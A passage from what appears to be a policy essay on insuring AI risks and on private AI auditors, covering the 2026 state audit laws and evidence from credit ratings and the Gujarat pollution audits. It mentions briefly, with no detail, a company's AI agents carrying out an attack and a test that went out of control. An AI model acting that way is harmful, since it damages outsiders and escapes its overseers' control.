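National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts similar AI exclusions in policies that protect directors and professional firms. In August, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers were preparing to exclude AI. Lucas (2026) wrote in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers had not checked their cover.

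An exclusion could make a deployer more careful, because the deployer then bears the whole loss. But this works only if the deployer knows it has lost its cover. If it doesn't, it takes the same risks as before, and a small company may be unable to pay the people it harms.

Cyber insurance has changed less. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, says that a company in Hugging Face's position could probably still claim on an ordinary cyber policy. The company whose agents carried out the attack would find it harder to claim. Its cyber policy may not cover damage to outsiders, and its professional liability policy would usually require someone to show that the company itself had done something wrong.

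Some insurers do sell AI policies. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is a thirtieth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the copyright case. AIUC and Testudo, a British company, sell AI insurance with backing from the Lloyd's of London market. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told the newspaper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but the small size of the policies on offer supports his claim.

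Insurers often test a model in simulations before they agree to cover it, so even a small policy can lead to an outside evaluation. Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October, plans to go further by monitoring a company's AI agents, blocking dangerous actions and insuring the risk that remains (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). If Harbor bears the losses itself, its income will depend on whether its monitor works, which would give it a stronger incentive than most safety companies have.

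Sellers publish few prices for these policies. The rates that Trout gives for related kinds of insurance, along with his estimate for AI catastrophes, show how much more expensive catastrophic cover would be:

| Type of cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Cost of $100 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 0.05 to 0.5 percent | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| Errors by technology companies | 0.3 to 3 percent | $300,000 to $3 million |
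| AI catastrophes (estimate) | 6 to 10 percent | $6 million to $10 million |

### A public backstop

Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have asked the US government to cover AI losses that are too large for private insurers. If the government did this for free, developers would have even less reason to prevent a disaster. A flat charge would not help much either, because careful developers would pay as much as careless ones. The old state funds charged owners of fuel tanks this way.

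Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory public scheme that charges each developer according to its risk. In Ball's example, the government would cover the $4.2 trillion that the company couldn't pay. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, the yearly fee would be $42 billion. The $10 billion precaution would halve that chance, saving the company $21 billion in fees on top of the $4 billion it already stood to save. The total saving of $25 billion equals society's gain and exceeds the precaution's price, so the company would buy it.

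The chance is again hard to estimate. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers' own, and rewarding honest answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and answers that are more common than predicted receive higher scores. This can encourage honesty even when nobody can check the answers. But a developer's staff would know that a lower estimate could save their employer billions of dollars, and the reward for honesty might be too small to outweigh that.

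The fee could also be badly wrong even if everyone answered honestly. At $42 billion a year, or about 5 percent of the company's value, it might stop the company from building the system at all. That could be the right outcome if the chance of disaster were 1 percent, but if it were 0.1 percent, the government's fee might have blocked a useful technology.

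## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check

Courts, insurers and public schemes need somebody to judge how careful a developer is. In 2026 several American states turned to private auditors for this and let each developer hire its own.

### The proposal for a market in oversight

These laws draw on a proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics.

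Under this plan, a government first sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, once they show that their methods achieve that outcome. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but can switch to another. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its customers and can fine them. The government keeps testing the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

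Private regulators are meant to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on safety, because all of them must meet the government's target. One that finds a cheaper way to spot dangerous driving in a car's data can charge less and win customers. Clark and Hadfield also hope the prospect of profit will draw money and engineers into regulation. They point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's whole budget was about $6 billion. They imagine OpenAI's safety and policy team leaving to start a private regulator. Governments would also have an easier job, because they would supervise perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

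Hadfield and Clark restated the plan in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and lawmakers have since taken up a milder version that uses independent verification organisations. These are private bodies, licensed or approved by a government, that check AI developers against a safety standard but usually can't fine anyone.

The plan works best when the government can measure outcomes, as it can by counting car accidents. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. Suppose two private regulators have two customers each. The lax regulator lets each customer run a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, while the strict one holds each customer's risk to 0.1 percent. After ten years, the lax regulator has an 82 percent chance of a perfect record and the strict one has a 98 percent chance. A government that looked only at results would probably see no difference between them.

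### Why a developer's choice weakens the check

A strict auditor costs a developer more than its fee, because it may demand repairs or delay a launch. If a lenient auditor holds the same licence, the developer saves money by switching to it. The strict auditor expects this, so it has a reason to soften its report. Even if no auditor softens a report, lenient auditors will take customers from strict ones.

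Some invented numbers show how closely a government would have to watch. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep it for five more years, so the relationship is worth $25 million. A harsh report raises the chance of losing the customer by 40 percentage points, which costs the auditor $10 million on average. Honesty pays only if

(chance of being caught) × (loss if caught) > $10 million

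If the government catches one false report in 20, an auditor must stand to lose more than $200 million to be deterred from filing one. But an auditor with three such customers would lose only $75 million in future fees if it lost its licence, so the government would need to catch more than 13 percent of false reports to deter it.

Lawmakers often forbid developers to tie an auditor's pay to its findings. This protects the auditor's fee for the current year, but the developer can still decline to renew the contract, so the $10 million loss remains.

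The small number of frontier developers makes this conflict of interest worse. Clark and Hadfield concede that competition between private regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI. Each customer would also provide a large share of an auditor's income. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and Clark and Hadfield suggest that an independent safety startup would have checked the plane better than Boeing's own employees did. It probably would have, but a startup that checks large airliners has very few possible customers besides Boeing.

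Auditors depend on their reputation, but that doesn't always stop them from risking it for one customer. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, and the scandal destroyed the firm. Andersen had revenue of about $9 billion when Enron collapsed in 2001, and Enron had paid it $52 million the year before. Although the account was a small part of Andersen's business, it mattered a great deal to the partners who handled it.

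*Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market mathematically and warns against paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. When a regulator checks carefully, developers learn to behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody, earns nothing and stops investing in better tests. The paper recommends that governments instead pay private regulators by default and withhold the money when a regulator misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found.

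### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies offer the longest record of what happens when firms pay for their own assessment. An agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, with triple-A as the best grade. Investors originally paid for these ratings. From the 1930s American regulators relied on them, for example by barring banks from buying bonds with poor ratings. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers, who by then needed a good rating to sell bonds to banks and pension funds.

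Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. To see what difference the payer made, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged companies, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

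Competition among credit rating agencies made their ratings less reliable, but a regulatory market needs competition to improve auditing. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which gained much more market share in some industries than in others. Where Fitch gained most, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

The largest failure involved securities built from home loans. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict of interest can't explain all of those downgrades, because the agencies, like many investors with their own money at stake, also underestimated how far house prices could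 fall. The earlier comparisons are better evidence of how ratings depend on who pays, since they look at the same bond or the same period.

Clark and Hadfield instead emphasize that nobody was supervising the rating agencies. The US securities regulator gave chosen agencies official status in 1973 but did not oversee their work, and it shielded them from lawsuits over bad ratings. They also cite research finding that S&P, after errors forced it to withdraw some ratings, won back business by being more optimistic than its competitors. They conclude that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards.

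### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly pollution audit from a private auditor they hired themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports on a two-year experiment with a system in which factories neither chose nor paid their auditors. The experiment covered 473 factories in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers put 233 factories under the new system and left the others to hire auditors as before.

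Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated the readings at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the actual level. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent readings showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

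The plants also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants differ from each other. The worst polluters cut the most. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the state could shut a plant down. In 2015 Gujarat's pollution regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

This experiment is the best evidence available on auditors' conflicts of interest, because plants were assigned to the new system at random. It can't show which change mattered most, since the treated plants got all of them. Part of the result should transfer well to AI, because a second team can repeat a test on an exact copy of a model, which is easier than measuring the same smoke twice. But pollution auditors can use an instrument to check emissions against a legal limit, while two honest AI auditors could disagree about whether a developer has reduced the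 risk of a catastrophe enough.

### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on private AI auditors in 2026, and the White House accord also covers audits. None of these measures adopts the system that worked in Gujarat.

| Measure | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What a good report earns | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nothing beyond meeting a legal duty | 1 January 2028 |
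| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants an audit | Company | Evidence in a lawsuit over harm | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Company, from a state register | Company | Nothing extra | 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | Company, from up to five approved bodies | No rule | Evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage | 1 July 2027, ending 30 June 2030 |
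| White House accord | Company | Company | No legal benefit | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year. When it passed in July, it was the only American AI law that required an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid it to take notes or make copies. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report.

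The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it, so the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. It also chooses the auditor, and the Act lets it change auditors every year. If the framework is as vague as many of those Stelling and colleagues assessed, a lenient auditor could pass almost anything. The maximum fine for a developer's first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

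Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the law relies on a profession that doesn't exist yet. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience with experts in frontier AI safety, and few firms meet both requirements.

California's main law on AI auditing is voluntary. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria for independent verification organisations, which may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates". If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version would have shielded certified developers from such lawsuits, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Dropping the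 shield made the law safer because a less valuable certificate gives developers less reason to seek a lenient auditor.

The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors, where people can report misconduct. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, auditors who hope to work for a developer soon after an audit still have a reason to please it.

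Connecticut gives its approved verifiers unusual freedom. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), an applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and a way to measure it, then agrees minimum standards with the state's consumer protection department. This reverses an important part of Clark and Hadfield's plan, in which the government would set the outcome. But the state can withdraw approval if a verified model causes the harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the verifier's method was at fault. A company also can't use its certificate in court if it behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction.

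The White House accord commits its signatories to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. The government therefore can't use it to assign an auditor or stop a company from replacing one it dislikes.

A national rule could have the same flaw. AI Frontiers reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations. The developers would typically choose and pay these organisations.

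### Supervising, assigning or replacing the auditors

Clark and Hadfield would still let developers choose their private regulators, but would have governments supervise those regulators closely. They point to an international scheme for medical devices, in which manufacturers pay private auditors and officials watch some of the audits. Five countries accept the resulting report, so a lax auditor would have to fool or capture several governments. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that the scheme is convenient for manufacturers, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say whether it worked.

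Their own account of Boeing shows how such supervision can fail. The US aviation regulator let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. One inspector who oversaw nearly 400 of these employees reviewed the work of just nine in a year.

Random assignment deals with the conflict more directly, because a developer that doesn't choose its auditor can't drop it for being strict. The fees would also have to be pooled, or a developer could still bargain with its assigned auditor over money. Illinois will charge large developers a share of what the law costs to run, and it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. If five developers each needed a $10 million audit every year, the pool would need $50 million a year, which is very little compared with what they spend on computing.

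Having the state assign auditors also has drawbacks. A new auditor needs months to understand a developer's systems, and each extra team with access to an unreleased model could leak it or, as Irregular did, lose control of a test. A fixed, non-renewable term of three years would give auditors time to learn the systems without giving them a reason to please the developer. There are only a few competent firms, and the state would also have to exclude any that sells other services to the developer it would audit.

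The main obstacle may be political. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign rating agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products. The final law ordered a study instead, and the securities regulator never introduced the system.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance, under which an insurer would pay the auditor. The insurer would want an honest audit because it pays for accidents, but this incentive is weaker for catastrophes because the policy limit caps its loss. A developer that can choose its insurer can also look for a lenient one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* notes that critics of the idea have documented insurers charging too little for risk to win market share.

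Government examiners could audit AI developers, as they do large banks. An examiner on a public salary doesn't need a developer's business, but the developer must also be unable to choose which agency examines it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and lenders could move to it by changing their legal status. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, did so in 2007 and had to sell itself the following year. Congress later abolished the agency. Public examiners can also be lenient. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule, and found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did.

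A second experiment in Gujarat, run by the same economists as the audit trial, doubled the number of government inspections at some plants, with the extra visits chosen at random. The plants complied only slightly more, apparently because inspectors were already good at finding the worst offenders. This suggests that assigned auditors should do the routine yearly checks, while scarce government experts repeat a sample of those audits and examine the developers that worry them most.
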